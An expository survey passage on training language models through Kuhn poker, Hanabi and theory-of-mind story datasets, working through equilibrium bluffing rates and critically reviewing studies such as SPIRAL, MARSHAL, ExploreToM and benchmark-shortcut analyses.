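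## Training on poker, where players bluff, and on Hanabi, where they cooperate

Werewolf players lie, argue, vote and deduce, so it is hard to tell which of these a model has learned from. Two card games separate these activities better. Poker players can mislead one another without speaking, while Hanabi players share a goal and can give each other only true information. Researchers have trained models on simplified versions of both games, and one team trained copies of the same model on each.

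### Kuhn poker and its equilibrium

Kuhn poker uses three cards, ranked from low to high as Jack, Queen and King. Ann and Bob each put one chip in the pot and receive one card, and the third card stays hidden. Ann passes or bets one more chip. If she bets, Bob must call by adding a chip or fold and lose the pot. If she passes, Bob can also pass, or he can bet, and then Ann must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The loser loses one chip, or two if someone called a bet.

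Some decisions are easy. A player should never fold the King or call with the Jack, and Ann should not bet with the Queen, because only a King would call. The difficult decisions are how often to bluff with the Jack and how often to call with the Queen. In an equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Kuhn poker reaches one at these rates:

| Decision | Probability |
|---|---|
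| Ann bets with the Jack | *a*, which can be anything from 0 to 1/3 |
| Ann bets with the King | 3*a* |
| Ann passes with the Queen, then calls Bob's bet | *a* + 1/3 |
| Bob bets with the Jack after Ann passes | 1/3 |
| Bob calls Ann's bet with the Queen | 1/3 |

To check these rates, start with Ann's Jack. If she passes, she loses one chip, because either of Bob's possible cards beats hers. If she bets, half the time Bob has the King and calls, which costs her two chips. The other half of the time he has the Queen and calls with some probability *c*. Her average result is

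½ × (−2) + ½ × [*c* × (−2) + (1 − *c*) × 1] = −1 + (1 − 3*c*)/2.

When *c* is 1/3, this equals −1, the same as passing, so Ann can't gain by bluffing more or less often.

Suppose Bob has the Queen and Ann bets. She bets with probability *a* when she has the Jack and 3*a* when she has the King, so *a* can't exceed 1/3. One in four of the bets Bob faces is therefore a bluff. If he calls, he averages ¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−2) = −1 chip, the same as if he folds.

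The same reasoning applies when Ann passes with the Queen and Bob bets. Bob always bets with the King and bets with the Jack a third of the time, so again one bet in four is a bluff. Ann therefore loses one chip on average whether she calls or folds.

That leaves the rate *q* at which Ann calls with the Queen. Compared with passing, Bob's bluff gains him two chips if Ann folds a Queen and costs him one more if she calls with a Queen or King. Ann always passes with the Queen and passes with the King a fraction 1 − 3*a* of the time, so Bob has nothing to gain from bluffing more or less when

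2(1 − *q*) − *q* − (1 − 3*a*) = 0, which gives *q* = *a* + 1/3.

At these rates Ann averages −1 chip with the Jack, −1/3 with the Queen and 7/6 with the King. Overall she loses 1/18 of a chip per hand, whichever value of *a* she chooses.

### Bluffing without a model of the opponent

Ann doesn't need to know anything about Bob to play this way. She could work out the rates from the rules, roll dice to decide when to bluff, and never average worse than −1/18 however he played. Her bluffs don't require Bob to be wrong about her strategy, because he couldn't profit from knowing that one bet in four is a bluff.

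Knowing more about Bob helps only if he makes mistakes. Suppose he never calls with the Queen, so *c* is 0. Ann then loses half a chip on average when she bluffs with the Jack, compared with a whole chip when she passes. If she bets with every Jack and passes with every King, she wins 1/9 of a chip per hand on average, whereas she loses 1/18 at the equilibrium rates. If Bob calls with every Queen, she loses two chips whenever she bluffs, so she should stop bluffing.

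Ann can exploit either mistake just by counting how often Bob calls. The zero-order agents in de Weerd and colleagues' simulations could do this, because they predict others' actions from past behaviour without attributing beliefs to them. Modelling Bob's beliefs becomes useful if he can adapt. He might notice that Ann now bets only with the Jack and start calling, so she would want to know what he had worked out about her.

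Poker can therefore reward belief modelling only while the players are still making and correcting mistakes. If two copies of a model learned to play at the equilibrium rates, neither would gain anything by modelling the other.

### What self-play on poker improved

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models by having them play three games against themselves: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker, and a negotiation game in which players trade resources they value differently. The reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The first player in Kuhn poker loses on average even with perfect play, so the researchers compared each result with the running average for that game and playing position. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

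The researchers tested the trained models on eight benchmarks, of which six covered mathematics, one graduate-level science and one a wide range of academic subjects. Training on all three games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 34.0% to 44.5% and the larger Qwen3-8B-Base from 39.5% to 49.6%. Models that had already had more training improved less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points and a distilled DeepSeek model gained 1.4.

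None of the eight benchmarks tests theory of mind. The closest to a social test was Truth and Deception, a game the models had not trained on. One player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other in conversation. This table shows how Qwen3-4B-Base did after training on each game.

| Training | Average on eight benchmarks | Wins at Truth and Deception against Gemini 2.0 Flash |
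|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 49.6% |
| Noughts and crosses | 41.3% | 79.9% |
| Kuhn poker | 43.4% | 81.6% |
| Negotiation | 40.0% | 82.8% |
| All three | 44.5% | 84.0% |

Training on noughts and crosses, which has no hidden information or bluffing, produced most of the improvement that poker did on both measures. An instruction-tuned model with no game training won 75.5% of its Truth and Deception games, so much of the rise from 49.6% may have come from learning to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which the base model had not been trained to do. When the three single-game models played Truth and Deception against one another, the poker model had the lowest win rate, at 45.4%, compared with 48.7% for the noughts and crosses model and 55.8% for the negotiation model.

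Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for recurring kinds of reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions, to find out what had carried over to mathematics. Working through cases one by one appeared in 72% of the late games and 71% of the late solutions. Calculating expected values appeared in 78% of the late games and 28% of the late solutions. Both kinds of reasoning are useful in poker but don't require a model of another mind.

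The third kind, recognising patterns, sometimes involved the opponent. In the researchers' example, a player with the Jack decides that betting "might exploit their aggressive calling pattern". The model identified a pattern in its opponent's play but drew the wrong conclusion from it, because a bluff with the Jack loses more on average when the opponent calls more often.

The choice of opponent made more difference than the choice of game. A copy that practised Kuhn poker only against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but its benchmark average was 33.4%, slightly below the untrained model's. This supports the idea that models learn more from an opponent that keeps adapting, though the skill learned here was mathematics. Plastic Labs, the company that asked whether the social skills needed for Mafia would carry over to life outside the games, took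 part in this study. The study can't answer that question because it didn't train models on such a game or test those skills directly.

### Rewarding better reasoning and adding more games

A model can win at poker with reasoning that is useless elsewhere. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, addressed this by having GPT-4 score the reasoning in a sample of games. One score, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is. Another, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether it develops over the game. If *A* is how much better than average the game went, training uses

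*A* × φ + 0.2 × ψ.

For a game with *A* = 1, fully abstract reasoning that develops well scores 1.2, while game-specific reasoning that neither develops nor deteriorates scores 0.

This method may discourage the part of poker closest to theory of mind. In Feng and colleagues' example of reasoning that scores near zero, a player folds the lowest card because the opponent's bet "usually indicates strength", which is a conclusion about what the opponent knows. Their high-scoring example lists the possible cases and calculates an expected value without considering the opponent.

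The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% before training to 20% after, a difference of only three questions out of 30. The researchers also trained a copy of the model on each game alone. Averaged over their nine benchmarks, the poker model scored 45.9%, the noughts-and-crosses model 44.9% and the negotiation model 44.6%. At Truth and Deception, the model trained on all three games won 80% of the time, compared with 72% for one trained by the earlier method, but with ten matches per game this difference means little.

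In *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models designed and programmed 26 new two-player games of placing pieces, betting or negotiating. The researchers checked each program against a second version written independently from the same rules. Qwen3-4B-Base first learned by imitating a larger model's play, which raised its average score on 13 benchmarks from 45.5% to 62.5%. Self-play then raised it to 64.9%.

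Imitating the same larger model on ordinary reasoning problems, with no games, raised the average to 60.8%. With only the three original games, the average reached 60.6%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the new games, or on games at all. The benchmarks covered mathematics, knowledge, logic and keeping track of objects and positions, so this study didn't test theory of mind either. One benchmark, Web of Lies, consists of logic puzzles about which speakers are truthful, not about what anyone believes.

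### How Hanabi works

In Hanabi, two to five players work together to build a stack of cards in each of five colours, from 1 to 5. The maximum score is 25, one point per card. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see every hand except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in one partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, which players can recover by discarding. The game ends if players make three wrong plays.

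To give a useful hint, a player has to know what their partner already knows, like the helper in the three-box example. Suppose the red and yellow stacks are empty and Ann holds a yellow 1 and two red 1s. If Bob points out her 1s, she can safely play any one of them. Once she has played the yellow one, she knows that the other two are 1s but not their colour, and playing another yellow 1 would be a mistake. Bob can now help by pointing out her red cards, whereas pointing out the 1s again would waste a token.

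Ann can also learn from Bob's decision to give a hint at all. If he uses one of the last hint tokens to point out her red cards, he probably wants her to play one. If she misreads his reason, she may end up with a false belief. But hints are always true and everyone hears them, so Hanabi players mostly have to track what their partners don't know rather than what they wrongly believe.

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this tracking matters. In one version of the test, the software listed what every player could deduce about their own cards. In another, models had to keep their own notes on this from turn to turn. Four strong models scored lower without the list, with drops of 1.2 points for o3, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini and about 3.7 for both o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok-3-mini kept more accurate notes than o4-mini, and without the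 list it averaged 14.9 points to o4-mini's 11.3. We would expect this if tracking knowledge helps, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

As with the boxes, players can do well at Hanabi by agreeing on a code. Earlier specialised Hanabi programs may have done this, since they scored about 24 out of 25 with copies of themselves but much worse with unfamiliar partners.

### Training on rated Hanabi moves

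Ramesh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 6,000 positions from games that o3 had played. A language model had rated the possible moves in each position from −1 to 1, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen for choosing highly rated moves. Qwen did not play with a partner during this training.

When the software listed what each player knew, the model's average score rose by 7.5 points, from about 4.8 to 12.3, which is the study's headline improvement of 156%. Without the list, the score rose by 6.6 points, a larger percentage increase (388%) because it started at only about 1.7. The model therefore gained slightly fewer points when it had to track knowledge for itself. In both versions it finished about three points behind o4-mini.

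The researchers had also trained a copy to imitate games by o3 and Grok-3-mini, which raised the score by only about one point. Their example from this copy is the best evidence that Hanabi training corrected a mistake about someone else's knowledge. All the stacks were empty, and the partner held a yellow 1 and a white 1. The untrained model considered pointing out the 1s but decided that the hint would be redundant, because the partner would "already know that from their own hand". It assumed that the partner knew something only the model could see, much like a child who expects Sally to look in the box.

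After imitation training, the model wrote that its partner couldn't tell which card was playable, and it pointed out the 1s. This looks like better belief modelling, but the model could also have simply learned to open by pointing out 1s, which is nearly always a good start. It still claimed that the hint would identify one card when it would identify two. The prompt also included the fact that the partner had received no hints, so the model didn't have to work out that part of what the partner knew.

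#### What the guessing game requires

The researchers used a group guessing game to test whether the benefits of training on rated moves extended to other kinds of cooperation. Ten copies of a model each choose a whole number, and they win if the numbers add up to a hidden target within 50 rounds. After each round, the copies are told only whether the total was too high or too low, not what the others guessed or how many players there are. The untrained model won 61.0% of 200 games and the trained one won 73.0%. A repeat of the test gave 60.5% and 71.5%, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

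Players in this game do have to consider what the others will do. Suppose the target is 423 and all ten players choose 30, for a total of 300. If each then adds 20, the total overshoots to 500. If they always chose the same number, they could reach only multiples of ten, never 423. Some have to change their guesses while others keep theirs, and a player who expects the rest to overreact can help by making a smaller change.

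But a player could also make smaller changes whenever the feedback switched from "too low" to "too high", without thinking about anyone else. Together with random differences between the players' guesses, that could be enough for the group to coordinate. Every player gets the same feedback, and the only private information is each player's own guess. The game is a reasonable test of coordination but a weak test of belief modelling, because nobody needs to notice that a partner has missed some news or believes something false.

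The trained model may simply have become better at using the history of the game. It also improved on questions about the order of events in long texts, from 37.2% to 43.6% on the longest ones. Its math score did not change. It solved 73.3% of the AIME 2025 problems at least once in ten attempts, both before and after training. The researchers did not train another copy on a competitive game, so the results can't show whether cooperation was responsible for the improvement in guessing.

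### Poker and Hanabi compared directly

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) came closer to the comparison this question needs. They used self-play to train three copies of Qwen3-4B, one on each of noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and Mini Hanabi, which has two colours and two numbers. They trained a fourth copy on all three games. The single-game copies had the same starting weights, training method and number of updates.

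The researchers tested every copy on all three games and on harder related games, including Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting, and Simple Hanabi, which has three colours. They also placed the copies in two systems where several agents answer mathematics and knowledge questions together, one in which the agents argue opposing sides and one in which they cooperate. The poker figures below are average chips won or lost per hand, combining both seats.

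| Training | Kuhn poker | Leduc Hold'em | Mini Hanabi (out of 4) | Simple Hanabi (out of 6) | Debating agents | Cooperating agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.14 | −0.66 | 1.20 | 0.83 | 72.5% | 79.1% |
| Noughts and crosses | −0.13 | −0.61 | 2.02 | 1.79 | 75.0% | 80.2% |
| Kuhn poker | −0.11 | −0.39 | 1.80 | 1.76 | 74.5% | 81.5% |
| Mini Hanabi | −0.13 | −0.57 | 2.22 | 2.04 | 73.7% | 81.5% |
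| All three | −0.13 | −0.49 | 2.17 | 2.21 | 76.0% | 82.2% |

#### Transfer between the games

The Kuhn poker column is a poor measure of bluffing because the opponent played the equilibrium strategy. Against that strategy, a player who always bluffs with the Jack does exactly as well as one who never does. The score falls only when a model makes plain mistakes, such as folding the King. A player who made none would break even over the two seats, so even the model trained on poker was still making some. Its improvement was also small enough that it could be due to chance. Every hand wins or loses at least one chip, so an average over 1,000 hands has a standard error of at least 0.03.

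Poker training helped most with the harder poker game, and Hanabi training helped most with both versions of Hanabi. But copies trained on other games made most of the same improvement at Hanabi. At Simple Hanabi, the poker copy gained 77% as much as the Hanabi copy, and the noughts-and-crosses copy gained 79% as much. Noughts and crosses gives a model no practice at working out what a partner knows, so most of the improvement probably came from something more general than learning a particular kind of game.

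The trained models improved partly because they wrote less. All of them had a small incentive to keep their answers short, and an overlong answer could lose a game. When Yuan and colleagues trained a model on noughts and crosses without this incentive, it lost 20.4% of its Mini Hanabi games to overlong answers, up from 9.6% with the incentive. Its score was 38.2% of the maximum instead of 50.5%, so more than half of the improvement over the untrained model disappeared.

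Mini Hanabi also required less belief tracking than full Hanabi can. The prompt listed the partner's cards and, next to each one, the colours and numbers the partner still thought possible, so the model had to use this information but didn't have to work it out. The model played with copies of itself in both training and testing, so it could also have learned a private convention.

The researchers trained one more poker copy, this time against the equilibrium strategy instead of against itself. It did about as well as the self-play copy at Kuhn poker but lost every game of noughts and crosses and scored zero at Hanabi. They attribute these failures to overfitting, meaning that the model learned habits that worked only in its training game. Training against this opponent may have another problem, because bluffing and not bluffing with the Jack earn the same average reward against it, so a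 model isn't rewarded for learning when to bluff.

#### Transfer to working with other agents

In the cooperative system, the Hanabi copy averaged 81.54%, the same as the poker copy. It should have done better there if cooperative training had taught it to understand its partners better. In the debating system, the poker copy scored 0.8 points higher than the Hanabi copy, but the copy trained on noughts and crosses did better than both. One extra correct answer on AIME moves these averages by almost half a point, so none of the differences between the three copies is convincing.

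Yuan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that cooperative games are necessary for transfer to cooperative work. Their evidence is that another copy, trained on poker and noughts and crosses but not Hanabi, scored 80.3% in the cooperative system, compared with 82.2% for the copy trained on all three games. But the copy trained on poker alone scored 81.5%. Either adding noughts and crosses lowered the score or differences of this size are mostly noise, and either way the comparison is weak evidence that Hanabi was essential. The researchers did not train a copy on Hanabi and noughts and crosses without poker, which would have shown whether bluffing was any more necessary.

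The researchers also give an example of what they regard as theory of mind. In the cooperative system, agents end a finished conversation with the word "TERMINATE". When a partner gave an answer without this word, the Hanabi copy inferred that the partner might be unsure of it. This is a useful inference about another agent's state of mind, but it is a single example, and the researchers don't report how often the untrained model or the poker copy made similar ones.

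The poker and Hanabi training differed in more than deception. Players win chips at the end of a poker hand, while Hanabi players score a point for each card played correctly, and only the Hanabi prompt described the other player's beliefs. So even a clear difference between the copies would have been hard to attribute to bluffing or cooperation alone.

None of the tests measured belief modelling directly, but other researchers could do so without training new models, because Yuan and colleagues have released theirs. They could give the poker and Hanabi copies the same false-belief and true-belief stories, and then a task such as Ackerman's team game, in which a model has to decide whether a teammate needs to be told something. The noughts-and-crosses copy would be a useful control, since it had the same amount of training on a game with no hidden information.

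## Training on stories and perspective-taking without deception

A model trained on poker or Hanabi learns about other minds, if at all, as a by-product of learning to play well. Researchers can also train a model directly to work out what others believe, by asking it what a character in a story believes and rewarding correct answers. This training doesn't require an opponent or lying. Small models trained this way have outscored GPT-4o on belief questions, but much of their improvement came from learning regularities in the stories.

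### Filtering a story to what a character knows

Perspective-taking means considering a situation as someone else sees it. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) turns it into a procedure with two prompts. In response to the first, the model lists only the events a particular character knows about. The second prompt contains this shortened story, in place of the original, and the question.

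In one example, a woman fills a cup with whole milk for a customer's latte. A man swaps the milk for oat milk without her seeing, and she then adds cinnamon. The question is what kind of latte she thinks the customer received. A model that answers from the full story will often say oat milk. The shortened story doesn't mention oat milk, so the model can answer correctly just by reporting what happened in it. The model needs theory of mind only in the first step, to shorten the story.

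This table shows how often GPT-3.5-Turbo answered false-belief questions correctly with different methods.

| Method | ToMi | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked directly | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 34.0% | 56.3% |
| Both steps in one prompt | 58.8% | 50.8% |
| Two separate prompts | 81.0% | 70.5% |
| Two prompts, with three examples of filtering | 85.5% | 90.5% |
| People filter the story, then the model answers | 96% | 96% |

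The people who filtered the stories didn't see the questions. The model was nearly always right when it used their versions, so most of its remaining mistakes must have been in working out what the character knew.

The procedure also passes one of the checks for shortcuts, since the model had not simply begun to assume that characters are wrong. BigToM has equal numbers of true-belief and false-belief questions, so the true-belief score is twice the overall score minus the false-belief score. When asked directly, the model scored 66.4% overall and 41.0% on false beliefs, which implies 2 × 66.4 − 41.0 ≈ 92% on true beliefs. With two prompts it scored 81.6% overall, which implies about 93% on true beliefs.

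GPT-3.5-Turbo is a very old model, and newer ones have little room left to improve on BigToM. Filtering is also harder outside these tests. A ToMi story contains everything that happened, so a character's perspective is part of it. When Wilf and colleagues tried 30 questions about real-life situations, the model had to add information as well as remove it. It sensibly guessed that someone who hadn't answered a message was busy with schoolwork, but in another case it invented the whole premise. A model that answers only from the character's version of events also can't identify where that version is wrong, which it would have to do to correct or exploit the mistake.

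### Writing stories that models get wrong

Training a model on belief questions requires many stories with reliable answers. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) built a system called ExploreToM to produce them. A language model first suggests a setting, such as a kitchen with three cooks and an apple. A program then combines events such as entering a room, moving the apple, salting it, or telling one person about it in private. The program tracks what every character believes after each event, so it can write questions and answers without relying on a language model's judgement. A language model can then turn the list of events into a more natural story.

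Randomly combined events make poor training material. When Sclar and colleagues generated simple stories at random, at least 78% of them left all the characters with the same beliefs, so a model could answer every question by tracking the facts. ExploreToM therefore searches for stories that a chosen model gets wrong. It gives each unfinished story the score

accuracy + 0.1 × (1 − share of random continuations that meet the designer's conditions),

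and extends the stories with the lowest scores. Suppose the model answers 4 out of 10 questions about a story correctly, and 30 of 50 random continuations would include the number of characters and events the designer wants. The score is 0.4 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.44. GPT-4o's score of 9% on difficult stories came from one set that this search produced, in which characters moved objects between rooms.

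Sclar and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 79,700 ExploreToM questions with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce the answers it is given. This table shows its scores on five benchmarks that weren't in its training data.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 68% | 95% |
| Hi-ToM | 30% | 59% |
| BigToM | 75% | 81% |
| OpenToM (a score from 0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.46 |
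| FANToM | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The model improved most on ToMi and Hi-ToM, whose stories, like many in ExploreToM, are mainly about people entering and leaving rooms and moving objects. It improved much less on BigToM and OpenToM, and not at all on FANToM. Sclar and colleagues attribute the FANToM result to the length of its conversations, some of which are more than three times as long as anything the model had trained on.

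As a control, they also trained five copies of the model on 85,000 examples each, varying only the share of stories in which characters' beliefs differed. A copy needed a high share of these stories to do well on ToMi, so practice at reading stories and answering in the right format can't explain the whole improvement. But the comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because a copy that never saw characters disagree could have learned that everyone always believes the same thing.

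### Reinforcement learning and the fourth order

Reinforcement learning seemed likely to teach something more general, because it rewards a model for reaching the right answer by whatever reasoning works. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The training set had 2,000 questions in the style of Hi-ToM, none beyond the third order, and 1,200 from ExploreToM. Each model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and earned a reward for a correct answer in the right format. The researchers also trained copies of the models on the same questions with supervised fine-tuning, which gave them only the answers.

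This table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Test | GPT-4o | Untrained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | 69.0% | 40.7% | 84.5% | 86.5% |
| New fourth-order questions | 46.2% | 17.8% | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| ToMi | 62.0% | 54.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| ExploreToM, plain events | 67.4% | 37.3% | 92.3% | 95.1% |
| ExploreToM, natural stories | 62.5% | 41.5% | 77.2% | 75.6% |

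A fourth-order question asks, for example, where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is. Most people would struggle with this, and the model had not been trained on such questions, so its score of 94.5% looks like impressive reasoning about minds.

Several other results make that unlikely. The copy that learned only from answers did almost exactly as well without writing any reasoning. A model with 0.5 billion parameters reached 85.8% on the same questions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model nearly doubled its score on Hi-ToM while its responses became 88% shorter. On fourth-order questions, GPT-4.1 rated DeepSeek-V3's reasoning higher than that of the trained 7-billion-parameter model (0.83 versus 0.72 out of 1), yet DeepSeek-V3 got only 58.7% of the answers right.

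The larger model's reasoning was useful even without its conclusions. When Lu and colleagues removed them and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, that model's accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 77.3%. Reinforcement learning also preserved the models' mathematical ability, whereas supervised fine-tuning reduced their scores on school mathematics problems almost to zero. But Lu and colleagues concluded that models may be able to solve these benchmarks without anything like human reasoning about minds.

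### Why a second study found no general improvement

Sarangi and Salam reached a more negative conclusion in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*. They used reinforcement learning to train seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one on each possible combination of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM. The models did well on the benchmarks they trained on. Accuracy on FANToM's yes-or-no questions, for example, rose from 27% to more than 90%. On OpenToM, which none of them had trained on, the seven models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, while the original model scored 59.2% when it reasoned step by step.

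The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

| | Lu and colleagues | Sarangi and Salam |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
| Training questions | 2,000 in the style of Hi-ToM and 1,200 from ExploreToM | 900 from each dataset in the mixture |
| Fourth-order questions, after training on lower orders | 94.5% | 94.2% |
| Hardest test of transfer | ToMi, which has similar events to Hi-ToM | OpenToM, and a new kind of question about FANToM conversations |
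| Change on that test | Up 26 points | Little or none |

Both studies used models of about the same size and got almost the same result on fourth-order questions. When Sarangi and Salam used tests that were less like the training data, the improvement disappeared. Even when the FANToM conversations were of the same kind, a model that had learned to say whether a given person held a false belief was no better than the untrained model at listing everyone who knew a fact.

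Sarangi and Salam also found that their Hi-ToM model did better as the questions became harder, scoring 73.3% on first-order questions, 77.5% on second-order, 86.7% on third-order and 94.2% on fourth-order. The untrained model did best on first-order questions. When they trained a model only on fourth-order questions, its first-order accuracy fell from 65.8% to 35.0%. Someone who can answer a fourth-order question, such as what Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks, should also be able to answer a first-order question about what Oliver thinks.

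### A rule that solves Hi-ToM

*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that explains these odd results. In nearly every Hi-ToM story, the answer is where the object was when the first person named in the question left the room.

Suppose five people enter a cellar where the corn is in a blue chest. Jackson leaves, then Charlotte moves the corn to a green crate, and Benjamin leaves last. Where does Jackson think Benjamin thinks the corn is? Jackson didn't see the move, so the answer is the blue chest, where the corn was when he left. For a first-order question, such as where Jackson thinks the corn is, the rule is the right method. But for a fourth-order question, it lets a model ignore three of the four people named in the question. The rule gives the right answer to 95% of all Hi-ToM questions and 99% of third- and fourth-order questions.

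Zhong and colleagues asked a language model to look for rules like this in eight datasets and also checked whether the wording revealed the answers. ToMi, Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM all had shortcuts. Questions that only require tracking where things are were the most vulnerable to shortcuts, and questions about intentions were less vulnerable.

Training on such data can make a model worse on other tests. Reinforcement learning on ExploreToM raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on that dataset from 62.0% to 94.3%, but lowered its score on Hi-ToM from 43.6% to 35.3%. Sarangi and Salam saw a similar fall, but Sclar and colleagues had found that ExploreToM training nearly doubled the Hi-ToM score. Sclar and colleagues used a different model, balanced the question types and trained on nearly 90 times as many questions as Sarangi and Salam did, so variety may matter as much as the source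 of the stories.

#### Results with the shortcuts removed

Zhong and colleagues then trained models on the four datasets in which they had found no shortcuts. On OpenToM, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.4% before training, 83.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 89.1% after reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning on belief questions came entirely from second-order questions, on which the model scored 87.7%, compared with 77.3% after supervised fine-tuning. When they rewarded correct answers without letting the model reason first, it scored only 78.7%, so the written reasoning mattered here, unlike in Lu and colleagues' results.

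The researchers also changed details in ways that reversed the correct answer, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". Accuracy fell by 7.9 points for the model trained with reinforcement learning and by 17.1 points for the one trained with supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that the reinforcement learning model relied more on the details that mattered.

Transfer to another dataset was real but modest. This table shows models trained only on OpenToM.

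| Test | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMATO, about what people in conversations think and want | 67.5% | 56.8% | 70.4% |
| ExploreToM | 62.0% | 63.5% | 71.0% |

A model trained on ToMATO itself scored 90.0%, an improvement of 22.5 points. Training on OpenToM improved the score by 2.9 points, about an eighth as much. Honest training on stories can therefore teach a model something that carries over to other stories, but most of what it learns still seems specific to the dataset.

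### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

Two other groups tried to prevent shortcuts by controlling how the model reasons. In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on 700 difficult multiple-choice questions written by experts. In one example, a robot named Grimmo, who lives underground and has never seen the sky or a human, stretches out its arms and spins. The model must decide whether Grimmo is imitating a cloud, a planet, a dancer or a glowing mushroom. The researchers wanted it to reason that Grimmo could have seen only the mushroom. A model rewarded just for correct answers started from the options instead and wavered between the cloud and the dancer.

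Social-R1 also rewards the reasoning steps before the answer. One judge checks that the model identifies the relevant clues, interprets them, works out the characters' goals and then responds, in that order. A second judge checks that each step fits the story. The model gets a lower reward if its reasoning is too long or repetitive.

The 8-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 58.8% to 72.7%, close to the 74.5% for OpenAI's o3. A copy rewarded only for correct format and answers reached 70.0%, so training on the difficult questions without judging the model's reasoning produced about four-fifths of the improvement. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it produced about half.

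The gains also varied widely between benchmarks. On SimpleToM, which tests whether a model can use what a character knows to predict what the character will do, the larger model's score rose from 61.8% to 96.8%. On a benchmark about white lies, it rose only from 46.6% to 50.8%. Deception training might be expected to help most with questions about lying, so it would be interesting to test Xiao and colleagues' defenders on that benchmark.

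In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (October 2026), Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues had models write one "if-then" rule before each answer. For a story in which Hannah moves a sweater after Noah has left, a good rule is that if Noah left before the move, he will look where he last saw the sweater. Models that learned to write rules through reinforcement learning averaged 74.2% across five sizes of Qwen2.5 and four benchmarks, compared with 67.0% for models that reasoned freely and 66.7% for models that learned only from answers.

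Most of this advantage probably didn't come from the rules. The rule-writing models had a short warm-up on worked examples before reinforcement learning, and without it their advantage over free reasoning shrank to 0.8 points. The reward also didn't check whether a rule made sense. For the story about the sweater, the smallest model wrote that if Noah enters the patio, "he will enter the bucket", yet models of that size averaged 78% on ToMi. Oh and colleagues trained and tested on the same four benchmarks, including ToMi and Hi-ToM, so their results can't show that the models learned more than the shortcuts.

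### From stories to conversations

These three 2026 studies tested models by asking them questions about other people, not by having them interact with anyone. Zhong and colleagues used stories, written conversations and videos; Wu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions; and Oh and colleagues used stories.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* They applied Wilf and colleagues' perspective-taking method and fine-tuning like Sclar and colleagues' to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, and reinforcement learning like Lu and colleagues' to Llama only. They rewrote the training stories in the first person to suit conversation. All the methods had raised scores on existing theory-of-mind benchmarks.

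No method produced a statistically significant improvement in conversations with simulated users about mathematics, physics, moral questions, programming and editing. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama's accuracy on physics questions fell by 6.6 points. The methods helped more with emotional support, where perspective-taking improved both models, but the largest overall gain on one of the two benchmarks was only 0.21 points on scores of about 7.5. Reinforcement learning made Llama's replies significantly worse on safety and ethics. The researchers asked 100 people to compare replies and concluded that the improvements were often too small for users to notice.

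This result is a reason for caution about transfer, but it isn't a decisive test of belief modelling. To help someone solve a physics problem, a model needs to understand physics much more than it needs to track what the person believes. Gong and colleagues also used training data with known shortcuts, so their results don't show what training on Zhong and colleagues' cleaner data would do. Ackerman's team game would be a better test, because a player scores by telling a teammate something only when the teammate doesn't know it.

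Models can also practice this kind of reasoning in interactions. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on bargaining and scheduling tasks. In one experiment, the model learned from examples of inferring what the other side wanted, acting, and then predicting the other side's next move. It did better in every negotiation task than a copy that learned from the actions alone. Skill at predicting the next move was associated with better results, but skill at inferring what the other side wanted was not. This fits Riemer and colleagues' distinction between literal and functional theory of mind, since correctly guessing what someone wants helps little unless the model uses that guess.

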